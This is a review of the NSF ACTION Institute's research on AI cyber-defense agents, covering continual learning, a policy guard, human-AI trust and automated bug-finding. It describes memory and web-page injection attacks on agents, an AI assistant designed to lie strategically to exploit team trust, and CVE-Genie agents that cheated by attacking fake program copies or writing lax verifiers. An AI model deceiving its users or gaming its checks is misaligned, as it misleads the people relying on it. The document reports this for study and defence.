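# The NSF ACTION Institute's research program on AI agents for cyber defense

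## The institute and the program it set out

ACTION, the AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation, is a university research institute that develops software agents to help defend computer networks. The University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) leads it, and Giovanni Vigna, a computer science professor there, directs it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the institute in May 2023 as one of seven new AI research institutes in a $140 million package. In that announcement, NSF named the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate and IBM as partners sharing ACTION's cost.

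The institute launched with a budget of $20 million over five years, according to *Hespanha – The ACTION Institute*, a 2023 article from UCSB's electrical and computer engineering department. The award runs from 1 June 2023 to 31 May 2028, according to the federal record on HigherGov, a database of US government awards. NSF had formally committed $8,278,210 of the money by late August 2024, about fifteen months into the award, so the total is probably much higher now. One line of the record shows $1 million charged to an NSF account for donations. This may be IBM's contribution, though the record doesn't list a donor.

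NSF's September 2023 booklet *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* lists ten university partners besides UCSB: Georgia Tech, UC Berkeley, Norfolk State, Purdue, Rutgers, the University of Illinois campuses at Chicago and Urbana-Champaign, and the universities of Chicago, Virginia and Washington. The institute now includes twelve campuses.

### The problem and the basic terms

Security analysts work largely from alerts, which are messages from monitoring software that an event matches a known attack or looks unusual. On its home page, the ACTION Institute makes two criticisms of this approach. First, modern systems are so large, and attackers change their methods so often, that people cannot process all the alerts and threat information they receive. Second, although many security products already use machine learning, each tends to automate one analysis task, for one part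 of a system or one step of the defense, so analysts still do most of the work of connecting the results.

The UCSB launch article describes a hypothetical attack on a highly automated city. Criminals plant a flaw in the software that runs the city's water and power, then spread through its systems in small steps until they can shut off both services. Each step looks like a glitch or an odd connection, so a detector that judges events one at a time has little chance of catching them. The article compares this scenario to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached several US government agencies through a vendor's monitoring software.

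ACTION's proposed remedy is software it calls an *intelligent security agent*, which observes a system, reasons about threats to it, and acts or advises, alone or with people. The award abstract, reproduced by UC Santa Barbara, says that these agents should keep learning for as long as they are in use. Researchers call this *continual learning*, which means learning new tasks or categories one after another without losing the old ones. The agents should also practise *human-agent teaming*, in which people and software divide work and decisions to make up for each other's weaknesses. In security practice, *threat intelligence* is knowledge about attackers, their tools and their methods that helps defenders prepare and respond, and *attribution* means working out which actor, group or campaign is behind an attack or a piece of malware.

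### Eight thrusts and one stack

The institute divides its research into eight "thrusts". Four of them, AI-1 to AI-4, work on basic AI methods. Their results are meant to form an *AI stack*, a shared set of methods for reasoning, learning, teaming and planning. The other four, SEC-1 to SEC-4, use the stack to build agents for successive stages of defense. According to NSF's booklet, the security work is also expected to reveal new problems for basic AI research.

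The table gives each thrust's question in plain words. The names in the last column come from the agenda for the June 2026 annual review (ACTION Institute, 2026). The agenda also lists Bo Li of Illinois Urbana-Champaign as the AI lead and Dongyan Xu of Purdue as the security lead.

| Thrust | Question | Leader in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-1: learning and reasoning with domain knowledge | How should agents store expert knowledge so that they can learn and reason with it for life, at scale and to a known quality? | Ambuj Singh, UCSB |
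| AI-2: human-agent interaction | How can people pass their knowledge to agents, and who should do which task? | Ming Yin, Purdue |
| AI-3: multi-agent collaboration | How can one measure what a group of agents can do while an adversary interferes and conditions change? | Jie Gao, Rutgers |
| AI-4: strategic gaming and tactical planning | Which models of an attacker's choices give guarantees about detection and help defenders deceive the attacker? | João Hespanha, UCSB |
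| SEC-1: assessment | Which weaknesses matter in this particular system, given how its parts depend on each other? | Gang Wang, Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| SEC-2: detection | How can agents spot intruders who try to evade them or tamper with them? | David Evans, Virginia |
| SEC-3: attribution | Who is behind an attack, and which attackers are working together? | Nick Feamster, Chicago |
| SEC-4: response and recovery | How can agents and people contain an attack, repair the damage and leave the system harder to attack again? | Elisa Bertino, Purdue |

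AI-4 relies on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Hespanha said in the launch article that this is needed because a protection against one type of attack can open a new weakness unless its designers consider how other parties will react. The institute wants this work to yield "provable guarantees" about a course of action, but a proof of this kind holds for a modelled attacker, and real attackers may behave differently.

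An invented example may help show how the eight parts of the plan should fit together. It does not describe a system the institute has built.

A monitoring tool at a water utility raises an alert at 2:40 one morning because an engineer's workstation has opened an encrypted connection to a server it has never contacted. An agent looks up the workstation in the utility's store of knowledge (AI-1) and finds that the machine has the software for reprogramming the programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run the pumps. An assessment agent (SEC-1) had already flagged the workstation's remote-support program, which has a vulnerability listed in the public CVE catalogue. The same flaw on a receptionist's laptop would have ranked far lower, because the laptop has no route to the pumps.

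A detection agent (SEC-2) has to link the new connection to a failed login two days earlier and to a small program that appeared on the workstation overnight, even though the intruder has disguised the traffic as a software update. Agents on the workstation, the firewall and the login server pool their observations, and their joint conclusion has to be reliable even if the intruder controls one of them (AI-3). An attribution agent (SEC-3) matches the server to a criminal group that usually sells its access to others, so a second group may follow.

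Cutting the connection would stop this intruder but also reveal that the defenders have noticed. Steering the intruder towards a decoy pump controller would gain information, at some risk. A planning method (AI-4) estimates how the intruder would respond to each move, and the agent presents both options to the engineer on call (AI-2). The engineer knows that a contractor was on site two days ago and mistyped a password, which no log records. That explains only the failed login, so the engineer decides to cut the connection. A response agent (SEC-4) isolates the workstation, restores it from a clean copy, checks the programs on the pump controllers and adds the episode to the store of knowledge.

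Tools of some kind exist for most of these steps. The plan is more ambitious in calling for every agent to work from the same record of what the system contains and what has happened to it, which the award abstract calls a "shared knowledge bank". Without that record, analysts would still have to carry findings from tool to tool, even if all eight lines of research succeeded. The institute can test the whole chain on its Globally Accessible Testing Environment (GATE), a cyber range, which is an isolated network for running attacks and defenses safely.

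### Earlier and rival designs

In 2016, seven years before ACTION began, NATO set up a research group to design a defensive agent for a much harsher setting. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes software for a single military vehicle, vessel or drone whose computers the enemy has probably already infiltrated. The enemy may be jamming communications, or the unit may have to keep radio silence, so a distant control center is often out of reach. Nobody on board can be expected to have the skill or the time to fight malware.

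The NATO agent therefore has to hide from the malware and plan and carry out a response mostly alone. It is allowed to delete or quarantine software, but only on the computer where it runs and under rules of engagement. Kott and colleagues accept that it may sometimes break the machine it is defending, and they weigh that risk against the death or destruction that an unopposed enemy could cause.

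Alexander Kott of the US Army's research laboratory later extended the argument to civilian machines such as self-driving cars and industrial robots. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls autonomy "a necessity, not luxury", because experts are scarce, malware can fake or block messages to a remote center, and some attacks leave only seconds to respond. The architecture has five functions:

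- sensing the state of the system
- planning and choosing actions
- collaborating with other agents
- carrying out the actions
- learning from the results

Most of this has a counterpart in ACTION's plan. Attribution is not among the five functions, which makes sense for an agent whose job is to keep a vehicle running. The two plans differ more in the role they give people. Kott's human operator works from a remote center and deploys, monitors and updates the agent when the link allows. Kott also wants a clear protocol for handing control back and forth. ACTION treats cooperation with people as a research question of its own, and its agents are meant to consult experts routinely.

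The designs conflict less than they seem to, since each suits its setting. An agent in a staffed operations center can ask an analyst a question, but a jammed drone cannot. However, waiting for a person slows the response, and agents that consult the analyst too often would bring back the overload they were supposed to relieve. ACTION's approach therefore depends heavily on the part of AI-2 that deals with dividing tasks between analysts and agents.

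In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory argue for building several narrow agents rather than one broad one. They were writing about reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Agents trained this way tend to do better with fewer actions to choose from, and adding an action usually means retraining them from scratch. Limiting an agent to one stage of defense, or to one function within a stage, keeps the number of actions small. Narrow agents are also easier to test, replace and fit in beside a security team's existing tools. Oesch and colleagues noted that, despite all the research, nobody was yet using autonomous defense agents in practice.

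ACTION's four security thrusts divide the work by stage in much the same way. The argument about short lists of actions is somewhat weaker now, because an agent built on a language model can often use a new tool without retraining if it is given a written description. The argument about easier testing and replacement still looks sound, because it does not depend on the training method.

In the 2023 article on the institute's launch, Vigna said AI was already in routine use for jobs such as spotting malicious documents, but "what we don't have are entities that are capable of reasoning." General-purpose language models now supply much of that reasoning. The team that won a US government contest in automated bug-finding in 2025 told Georgia Tech that its members had started out skeptical of AI and ended up convinced by it. ACTION can therefore start with capable models that companies have already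 trained, and its remaining work is to give them security knowledge, check their results and protect them from manipulation.

### Which work counts as ACTION's

Judging the program means deciding which results belong to it. The best evidence is the grant acknowledgement, where researchers list who funded their work, but it seldom shows how much of the credit is ACTION's. For example, *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a paper on AI for threat intelligence, acknowledges both ACTION's grant, number 2229876, and a separate Office of Naval Research award, without specifying which paid for what.

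The ACTION Institute held its first annual review in June 2024. At the third, in June 2026, researchers from all twelve campuses presented their work to the funders and answered questions from NSF's reviewers (ACTION Institute, 2026). The agenda lists 19 posters and marks eight as a "Highlight Project", including ARTIPHISHELL, a system that finds and repairs software flaws. This label is the closest the institute has come to publicly stating which projects it considers its best.

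The ACTION Institute's [publication list is much broader] than the program it set out. Besides papers on malware and continual learning, it includes work on viral marketing, hierarchical clustering and the spread of truth in social networks. Some of this work may eventually feed into the AI stack, but some looks like what the same professors would have published without the institute.

Assigning a project to a thrust is also hard, because posters and news items rarely name one and the researchers work across several. AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid*, a directory of NSF's AI institutes, lists Hespanha under multi-agent collaboration, strategic gaming and detection. It lists Christopher Kruegel, one of the ACTION Institute's leaders, under assessment, detection and attribution. Inferring a paper's thrust from its authors is therefore often unreliable.

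The institute's own news is the least reliable guide to credit, as its changing account of ARTIPHISHELL shows. Shellphish, a hacking team founded at UCSB in 2005, built the system for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA. In 2024 DARPA named Shellphish one of seven finalists, each of which would receive $2 million (DARPA, 2024). At the time, the institute said only that two of the finalist teams "have ties to ACTION" (ACTION Institute, *AIxCC Finalists*). After the 2025 final, it described ARTIPHISHELL as built on its foundational research and called its own mission the system's "architectural blueprint".

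Both accounts may be fair, since Vigna directs the institute and advises the team, and the two presumably share ideas through the people they have in common. But Shellphish is eighteen years older than ACTION, had DARPA funding, and has many members who work elsewhere. Arizona State University, which is not among the partners in NSF's booklet, celebrated the same result as its own in *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition*.

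Smaller items follow the same pattern. Under the headline "ACTION Benchmarks Used in Industry", the ACTION Institute reported on two AI tests that a doctoral student and two undergraduates had "helped build". In November 2026 it announced a conference prize for "ACTION Researchers"; the winning team came from UCSB, Google and George Mason University. An acknowledgement of the grant is stronger evidence that work belongs to the institute's program than such a headline, and a shared professor is weaker evidence than either.

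## How the agents represent knowledge, keep learning and work with people

ACTION's first three AI thrusts deal with what an agent knows, how it works with people and how it works with other agents. Judging by their subjects, two projects fit AI-1 well: a method for continual learning, and a guard that checks other agents' actions. Both papers acknowledge the institute's grant. The closest matches for AI-2 are a study of human-AI teams and a benchmark of office work. Their ties to ACTION are looser, since the US Army paid for the first and the evidence linking the second to the institute comes mostly from the institute's own news. None of the four projects used security data or security analysts, so how well their results would carry over to defenders is a matter of judgment.

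### Learning new classes without losing the old ones

When a neural network is trained only on new classes, it gradually loses its ability to recognize the old ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose a network has learned to recognize fifty malware families and is then trained only on examples of ten new ones. The network stores what it has learned in millions of numbers, called weights, which all the families share. Training adjusts these weights to reduce the network's error on the training examples. Because none of the new examples come from the old fifty families, the adjustments gradually overwrite the settings needed to recognize them. The network also becomes biased toward the new labels, because every new example has one.

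The simple solution is joint training, which means retraining on old and new examples together. But each retraining takes longer than the last, and all the old data must be kept, which can be awkward when they are customers' files or network logs. So researchers treat the accuracy of joint training as the target and look for ways to reach it with less training time or stored data.

*AnaCP* (Momeni, Xiao and Liu, 2025) avoids most of the nudging. It starts with a large image model trained by others, adjusts it once on the first batch of classes, and then freezes it. The frozen model only converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a separate classifier learns to use those features to tell the classes apart.

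A formula gives the classifier's weights directly. Let X be a table with one row of features per example, and Y a table recording each example's class. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights W that fit Y best while staying small:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here λ sets how strongly the method penalizes large weights, and I is the identity matrix. The formula uses the data only through two sums, XᵀX and XᵀY. When new classes arrive, the method adds their contribution to each sum, recomputes W and can then discard the new examples. The result is the same W that training on all the data at once would give, just as a running total and a count are enough to update an average.

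Earlier methods already worked like this. Their weakness was that the frozen features might not separate the new classes well, and AnaCP adds a layer that rearranges the features without any gradual training. It first expands each feature list to 5,000 numbers through a fixed random mixing, giving a larger table Z. It then picks a target point for each class. The natural choice is the average of the class's original features, but similar classes have averages that lie close together, so AnaCP first moves the averages apart. The weights of the new layer are:

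W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ MNP

M contains each class's average in the expanded features, N contains the number of examples in each class, and P contains the target points. The method can update all three from stored totals. The layer pulls examples of the same class towards one point and keeps different classes apart.

The new layer changes whenever new classes arrive, so a final classifier fitted to its earlier output would no longer match its current output. AnaCP therefore generates 100 artificial feature lists per class from the class's stored average and a measure of spread shared by all classes. It passes these lists through the current layer and fits a new final classifier to the output.

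Momeni and colleagues tested the method on five public image collections, splitting the classes of each into ten batches that arrived one after another. They ran each test with two pretrained models, DINO-v2 and the weaker MoCo-v3. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly after the last batch.

| Image collection | AnaCP, DINO-v2 | Joint training, DINO-v2 | AnaCP, MoCo-v3 | Joint training, MoCo-v3 |
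|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 (everyday objects) | 92.2 | 93.4 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renderings) | 86.6 | 88.8 | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 90.6 | 89.9 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| TinyImageNet (mixed objects) | 87.4 | 88.8 | 79.3 | 82.5 |
| Cars | 90.7 | 89.9 | 78.7 | 82.0 |

With the stronger model, AnaCP's final accuracy ranges from 2.2 points below joint training to 0.7 points above it. With the weaker model, it is always lower than joint training, by up to 6.2 points. AnaCP is also much faster, taking just over nine minutes on CIFAR100 compared with almost two hours for joint training. Forgetting was close to zero. In a test that told the system which batch each image came from, accuracy on the first ten CIFAR100 classes was 98.7% just after it learned them and 98.6% after nine more batches.

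When Momeni and colleagues removed the new layer but kept the same kind of final classifier, accuracy fell by only about 0.7 to 1.5 points. Most of the performance comes from the pretrained model and the random expansion, and they conclude that a strong pretrained model is the key to continual learning. For ACTION, the question is then whether equally good pretrained models exist for program code, login records and network traffic.

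Security data also change in a way that these image collections do not. Malware authors rewrite their programs to escape detection, so an old family can start to look different. AnaCP's sums give old examples full weight forever, which prevents forgetting but would also keep outdated examples in the classifier. Momeni and colleagues leave such changes to later work. According to the ACTION AI Institute, a student project at Georgia Tech in summer 2026 took up the related problem of how to verify that a threat-detection model can adapt when the network or the time period changes.

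### Turning written policies into checks

An agent that can disconnect machines is useful to an intruder who can trick it. Attackers can trick agents built on language models by planting instructions in the pages they read or the memory they consult. Most organizations already have written policies on who may do what. In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) use a second agent to enforce such policies by inspecting each of the first agent's actions.

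In advance, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extracts the individual policies from the policy documents and translates them into rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, next or until something else happens. Each rule combines *predicates*, statements that are true or false at a given moment. Further passes correct rules that misstate the policy, split compound rules and merge duplicates. The system then groups the rules by action, so it doesn't have to check the rules on purchases when an agent tries to delete a file. Finally, it learns a weight for each rule from examples of safe and unsafe behavior. Experts can review the rules at the end, but the method doesn't require this.

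When the protected agent chooses an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that action and works out which predicates are true. To do this, it can search the agent's history, ask a model a yes-or-no question or call a content-moderation service. It then runs code to test each rule.

A small invented rule shows the last step. Suppose the water utility's policy forbids disconnecting a computer that controls the pumps until the engineer on call has approved. As a rule:

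always: (disconnect AND controls pumps) → approved

An agent proposes to disconnect the engineer's workstation. ShieldAgent finds that the workstation controls the pumps and that nobody has approved disconnecting it. Going ahead would break the rule that requires approval, while holding back would keep it. ShieldAgent scores each option as *e* raised to the total weight of the rules that option keeps. If this rule has a weight of 2, going ahead scores 1 and holding back scores about 7.4, or 0.12 and 0.88 as shares of the total. ShieldAgent allows an action only if its share minus the share for holding back reaches a threshold that the user sets. Here the difference is −0.76, so with a threshold of zero ShieldAgent rejects the action. Once the engineer approves, both options keep the rule, so the difference is zero and ShieldAgent allows the action.

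A second rule, with a weight of 3, might require disconnecting any computer that is sending data to an attacker. If the workstation is doing so and the engineer has still not approved, disconnecting it follows the second rule but breaks the first. The difference becomes +0.46, so ShieldAgent allows the action without approval, although it would still report the broken rule. Chen and colleagues have a good reason to use weights, since some extracted rules are wrong and treating every rule as absolute would block too many harmless actions. But a requirement for human approval gives little protection if other rules can outweigh it, so a security team would probably want to treat a few rules as absolute.

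The test set contains 3,110 samples, built from 960 instructions across six web settings such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. Chen and colleagues used two known attacks to make a web agent break its policies. One attack corrupted the agent's memory, and the other altered the pages it visited. People then checked the labels. The table averages the results over both attacks. "False alarms" are safe runs that the guard flagged.

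| Guard | Accuracy | False alarms | Calls to GPT-4o | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question to GPT-4o about the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o checks every rule in turn | 81.8% | 16.6% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier system | 83.1% | 12.5% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent beats the best rival by 8.4 points on the memory attack and 6.9 on the altered pages. The savings reported in the paper's abstract, 64.7% fewer calls and 58.2% less time, are relative to checking every rule in turn, the slowest method in the table. Asking GPT-4o a single question is five times faster than using ShieldAgent, but far less accurate.

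At a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, a security team would see 48 needless stops in every thousand harmless runs, and someone might have to review each one. The two attacks also targeted only the web agent, whereas an intruder who knew about the guard would try to fool both. In a separate test, ShieldAgent gave the web agent feedback while it worked. The share of completed tasks on the code-hosting site that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke a rule.

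### When people rely on a bad adviser

A guard of this kind can catch a forbidden action, but a compromised agent can also do damage by giving bad advice, which may not break any rule. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 75 university students in 25 teams. Co-author Ambuj Singh leads AI-1, and the work was shown at ACTION's 2026 review, but the Army Research Office funded it.

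Each team of three played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In every round the players answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, so its score depended on knowing whom to trust. For the first ten rounds the assistant was honest and gave the right answer 75% of the time. For the last fifteen it tried to lower the team's score by predicting how the players' trust would change and giving wrong answers when it expected them to do the most harm for the least loss of trust.

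The researchers compared two versions of this assistant. One predicted trust with a simple model from psychology, and the other with a neural network trained on data from players. Teams scored lower with both versions than in their honest rounds, but the drop was statistically significant only for the neural network (p < 0.01, compared with p = 0.12 for the psychological model). Musaffar and colleagues show the size of the drop in a chart but do not state it as a number in their discussion of the results.

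Any assistant that became less accurate would have caused some of that loss, since points given to a wrong answer earn nothing. Tiredness could also have contributed, and no group of teams had an assistant that stayed honest to the end for comparison. The difference between the two versions (p < 0.05) is better evidence that exploiting trust adds to the harm, unless the neural-network version lied more often.

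Players learned to distrust the assistant only after it had made them lose points. They did not learn to rely more on their best teammate or less on their worst. Given the teams' chat logs and past results, several language models from 2024 and early 2025 divided the points about as well as the students. The models were no better at resisting the attack, and all of them scored significantly lower in the rounds under attack.

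The students saw the right answer after every round of the game, but a security analyst who wrongly closes an alert on an agent's advice may learn of the mistake months later, or never. This lack of feedback also hinders the attacker, because the attack relied on knowing who had been right, and Musaffar and colleagues doubt that it would work well outside the laboratory. Even so, an agent's good record is weak protection if an intruder can take over the agent after the analyst has come to trust it. One defense would be to mix in cases with known answers, so that a change in the agent's accuracy shows up quickly. Another would be to have analysts check the evidence for the few decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

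An attacker can also benefit from making analysts distrust an agent, because an agent they ignore is nearly as useless to a security team as one that misleads them. Musaffar and colleagues cite two 2023 papers by Ming Yin, the leader of AI-2, and collaborators. One models how people's trust in AI advice and their reliance on it develop, and the other studies attacks designed to reduce both. The first appeared before ACTION's award began and the second about two months after, so they reflect the expertise Yin brought to the institute more than the institute's own work.

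### Which work people want to hand over

AI-2 also studies who should do which task, and *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to decide. It starts from WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the duties of their own occupation from 1 to 5 by how much they would like AI to take them over. It selects 35 occupations with an average rating above 3, favoring those with the largest total wages, and turns their duties into 130 tasks.

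Reporters, for example, particularly wanted agents to check facts against reference material. In the corresponding task, an agent receives several years of water-quality records along with official guidance. It must find the readings that exceeded the limits, identify the communities at risk and prepare material for a story.

Another language model grades the work against an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria per task. Each group of criteria follows a line of reasoning, and an agent earns the group's points only if it meets every criterion in it, so a correct figure reached by the wrong method earns no points.

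In May 2026 the best of 36 combinations of model and software, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks. Scores had risen by September, when Meta's scorecard for a model launch, reproduced in eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.3*, listed Claude Opus 5 at 65.7% and Meta's own model at 64.9%. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a more capable series in October, so the record is probably higher now. The software a model runs in also affects its score. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% in one program and 33.1% in another.

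Li and colleagues dropped any task on which their trial agents, taken together, failed to meet more than 90% of the grading standards, so the scores exclude work that was beyond the agents of the time. The scores also measure only how well agents do the work, although the survey covers what people want to delegate. Nobody tested whether workers would use the results or notice the mistakes in them.

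Security analysts are not among the 35 occupations that JobBench lists; the nearest are IT managers, user-support specialists and web administrators. ACTION could repeat the exercise for its own field by asking analysts to rate duties such as sorting alerts, writing incident reports and isolating machines. It would also need to rate how much damage a wrong or manipulated agent could do in each duty, because analysts may gladly give up sorting alerts even though a compromised agent doing that work would help an intruder.

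### How a group of agents can agree on a mistake

AI-3 concerns agents that work with one another. Jie Gao, who leads it, also leads theoretical research at Rutgers on how members of a network learn the truth from each other. That research studies social networks rather than groups of security agents. William Guo and Edward Xiong's student project there in summer 2025 led to a paper at AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems, according to the ACTION AI Institute. Xiong presented a poster, *Truth Learning in a Social Network*, at the institute's review that June. ACTION funded a follow-up project with three more undergraduates in summer 2026.

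In the textbook version of the problem, agents decide one after another whether something is true. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier agents decided, but not their clues. If the first two agree, the third does best to copy them, even when its own clue points the other way. The same holds for every later agent, so if the first two are wrong, all the others will be too. This mistaken agreement is called an *information cascade*. If agents facing a tie trust their own clue, it eventually takes hold about 16% of the time. A majority vote among a hundred agents that had not seen each other's answers would almost never be wrong.

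The same thing could happen to the agents on a utility's workstation, firewall and login server if they passed on only their verdicts. They would avoid it by sharing the underlying evidence, or by each committing to a verdict before seeing the others'. The textbook model also assumes that every agent is honest and that their errors are independent, but AI-3 is supposed to cover networks in which an adversary interferes. If an intruder controls only the first agent in the line and the others do not know it, the chance of a wrong cascade rises from about 16% to about 41%.

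## Finding vulnerabilities and gathering threat intelligence

Defenders need to know which of their own weaknesses an attacker could use, and who might use them. ACTION covers the first under SEC-1 (assessment) and the second under SEC-3 (attribution). Judging by their subjects, two of the institute's highlight projects from 2026 seem to fit SEC-1. ARTIPHISHELL fixes bugs, and CVE-Genie recreates known flaws so that researchers can study them. DeepCapa, which identifies what a piece of malware can do, and *From Payload to Plugin*, a study of malicious code injected into websites, seem to fit SEC-3.

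### How ARTIPHISHELL finds and repairs a flaw

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, each system had to work without human help. ARTIPHISHELL starts from the source code of a C or Java program, together with its *harnesses*, small programs that each feed input to one part of the software. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code of all seven finalists and counted 53 components in ARTIPHISHELL. A central platform launches components as needed and passes results between them.

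ARTIPHISHELL first lists suspicious places in the code. Code-scanning tools and language models each suggest candidates, and a weighted vote ranks them. ARTIPHISHELL then uses two methods to look for an input that triggers a flaw. One is *fuzzing*, which runs the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Language models help the fuzzer by writing scripts that produce input in the right format and by adding notes to the code that mark when the fuzzer is making progress. ARTIPHISHELL was the only finalist to add such notes.

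In the other method, a language-model agent uses a debugger and records of earlier runs to study the code around a suspicious place. It looks first for an input that reaches that code, then for one that makes the code fail. Even the agent's unsuccessful attempts can give the fuzzer a useful starting point, and the agent can use the fuzzer's output to see which parts of the program the fuzzer has already reached.

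A *proof of vulnerability* is an input that makes the program misbehave in this way. Language models often report bugs that do not exist, so a reproducible failure is much better evidence than a model's report alone.

Repair is harder, partly because the mistake may lie far from the line where the program crashes. ARTIPHISHELL combines crash statistics, scanner reports and other clues to rank the likely causes. It then writes patches in two ways. In one, several agents divide the work of diagnosing the fault, writing the fix and criticizing it. In the other, conventional program analysis narrows down the problem before the system asks a language model once for a small fix.

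For each patch, ARTIPHISHELL rebuilds the program, retries up to 20 inputs that triggered the flaw and runs the project's tests. It also uses a language model to check whether the fix is genuine and fuzzes the patched program for five minutes. It waits at least an hour before submitting patches so that it can choose a small set that covers all known crashes.

The ACTION Institute has called the resulting fixes "mathematically sound", which is too strong because tests and fuzzing can reveal errors in a patch but cannot prove it correct.

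### Fifth place in the DARPA final

The final ran for about 143 hours in 2025. The scored tasks contained 63 known flaws in widely used open-source software, most of them planted by the organizers. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two, and faster submissions earned more. Teams also earned points for judging bug reports and for correctly linking their findings.

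Shellphish came fifth of seven. The table uses the figures that Zhang and colleagues took from the competition database, leaving out duplicate submissions.

| Team | Points | Proofs submitted (correct) | Patches submitted (correct) | Spent on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 (100%) | 37 (83.8%) | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 31 (90.3%) | 24 (79.2%) | $21,100 |
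| Theori | 210.7 | 55 (61.8%) | 63 (31.7%) | $11,500 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 35 (80.0%) | 60 (23.3%) | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 31 (90.3%) | 11 (100%) | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 45 (91.1%) | 4 (75.0%) | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 (100%) | 3 (33.3%) | $600 |

Shellphish was the only team without a wrong patch, but it submitted only 11 patches, compared with 28 correct proofs. Zhang and colleagues think that strict filtering and the flaws it happened to patch probably contributed to its perfect record. Shellphish used less than 6% of its language-model budget. The team later reported that it had configured that budget incorrectly, which may partly explain its low spending and few patches.

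Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to how reliably the systems kept running, so ARTIPHISHELL's fifth place is weak evidence about its methods. Many of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, which won, but they had the organizers' data and also report their own system's failures, including that it silently failed on every task from a Java project called poi.

Together, the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted. Zhang and colleagues later put that number at 25. But the planted flaws were not especially hard. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) that curl's were "rather straight forward". In tests by Zhang and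 colleagues, ordinary fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63.

ACTION also misstates the finalists' costs when it says they identified and patched a vulnerability for about $152 on average. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Andrew Carney defines that figure as the cost of any scored success, which could be a single proof or a correct verdict on a bug report. Finding and patching a vulnerability would usually count as at least two successes.

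DARPA's funding also limits how much credit ACTION can take for ARTIPHISHELL. Arizona State University reported that Shellphish received $1 million in March 2024 for early work on the system and had won $3 million in total by that September. ACTION's budget averages $4 million a year for twelve campuses, so DARPA probably paid for most of the work of building ARTIPHISHELL. UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025) credits two years of work by professors and dozens of students and doesn't mention ACTION.

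All seven finalists agreed to publish their code, and the AIxCC archive links to ARTIPHISHELL's. The system has also become the basis of a startup. Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder* traces the company's origins to the 25-person contest team.

### Recreating known flaws with CVE-Genie

Administrators can learn from a CVE entry which software to update, but the entry seldom includes what a researcher needs to study the flaw, such as a working copy of the vulnerable program and a way to trigger the fault. Recreating these by hand is slow. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project in which 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 Linux flaws, or nearly ten hours per flaw.

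CVE-Genie, the system they built to automate this, takes a CVE entry and works in four stages:

1. It downloads the latest vulnerable version of the program and gathers the public description, any security advisory and the developers' fix. A language model condenses all this into a summary for the later stages.
2. One agent reads the project's files and plans how to install it, and another carries out the plan.
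3. An agent writes a script that triggers the flaw and runs it against the installed program.
4. Another agent writes a *verifier*, a separate program that runs the script and reports success only if the flaw really occurred.

If everything works, CVE-Genie saves the whole virtual machine along with both scripts, so that others can repeat the test.

In each of the last three stages, a second language model, called a critic, reviews the first one's work. Critics are needed because the agents sometimes cheat. For example, when an installation failed, some models built a simplified imitation of the program and attacked that instead.

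The critics also catch weak tests. One entry concerned sqlparse, a Python library that crashes on deeply nested input. The first verifier accepted any output containing the name of the expected error, so a script could have passed by printing that name. After the critic flagged this, the agent wrote a verifier that checked the library's version and confirmed that the error came from inside the library.

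Some flaws cause no crash. In lunary, a web application, anyone could delete other people's data without permission. For that flaw, the verifier put a record in the database, ran the script, and checked whether the record had disappeared.

Ullah and colleagues tried CVE-Genie on 841 entries published between June 2024 and May 2025, all for software with public source code. It reproduced 428 of them, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per entry. For 231 of the 428, nobody had published a working demonstration of the flaw. CVE-Genie reproduced 73% of the flaws in code libraries, 45% in web applications, 41% in embedded and networking software and 18% in desktop programs. The restriction to public source code matters for a water utility because much industrial software is closed-source.

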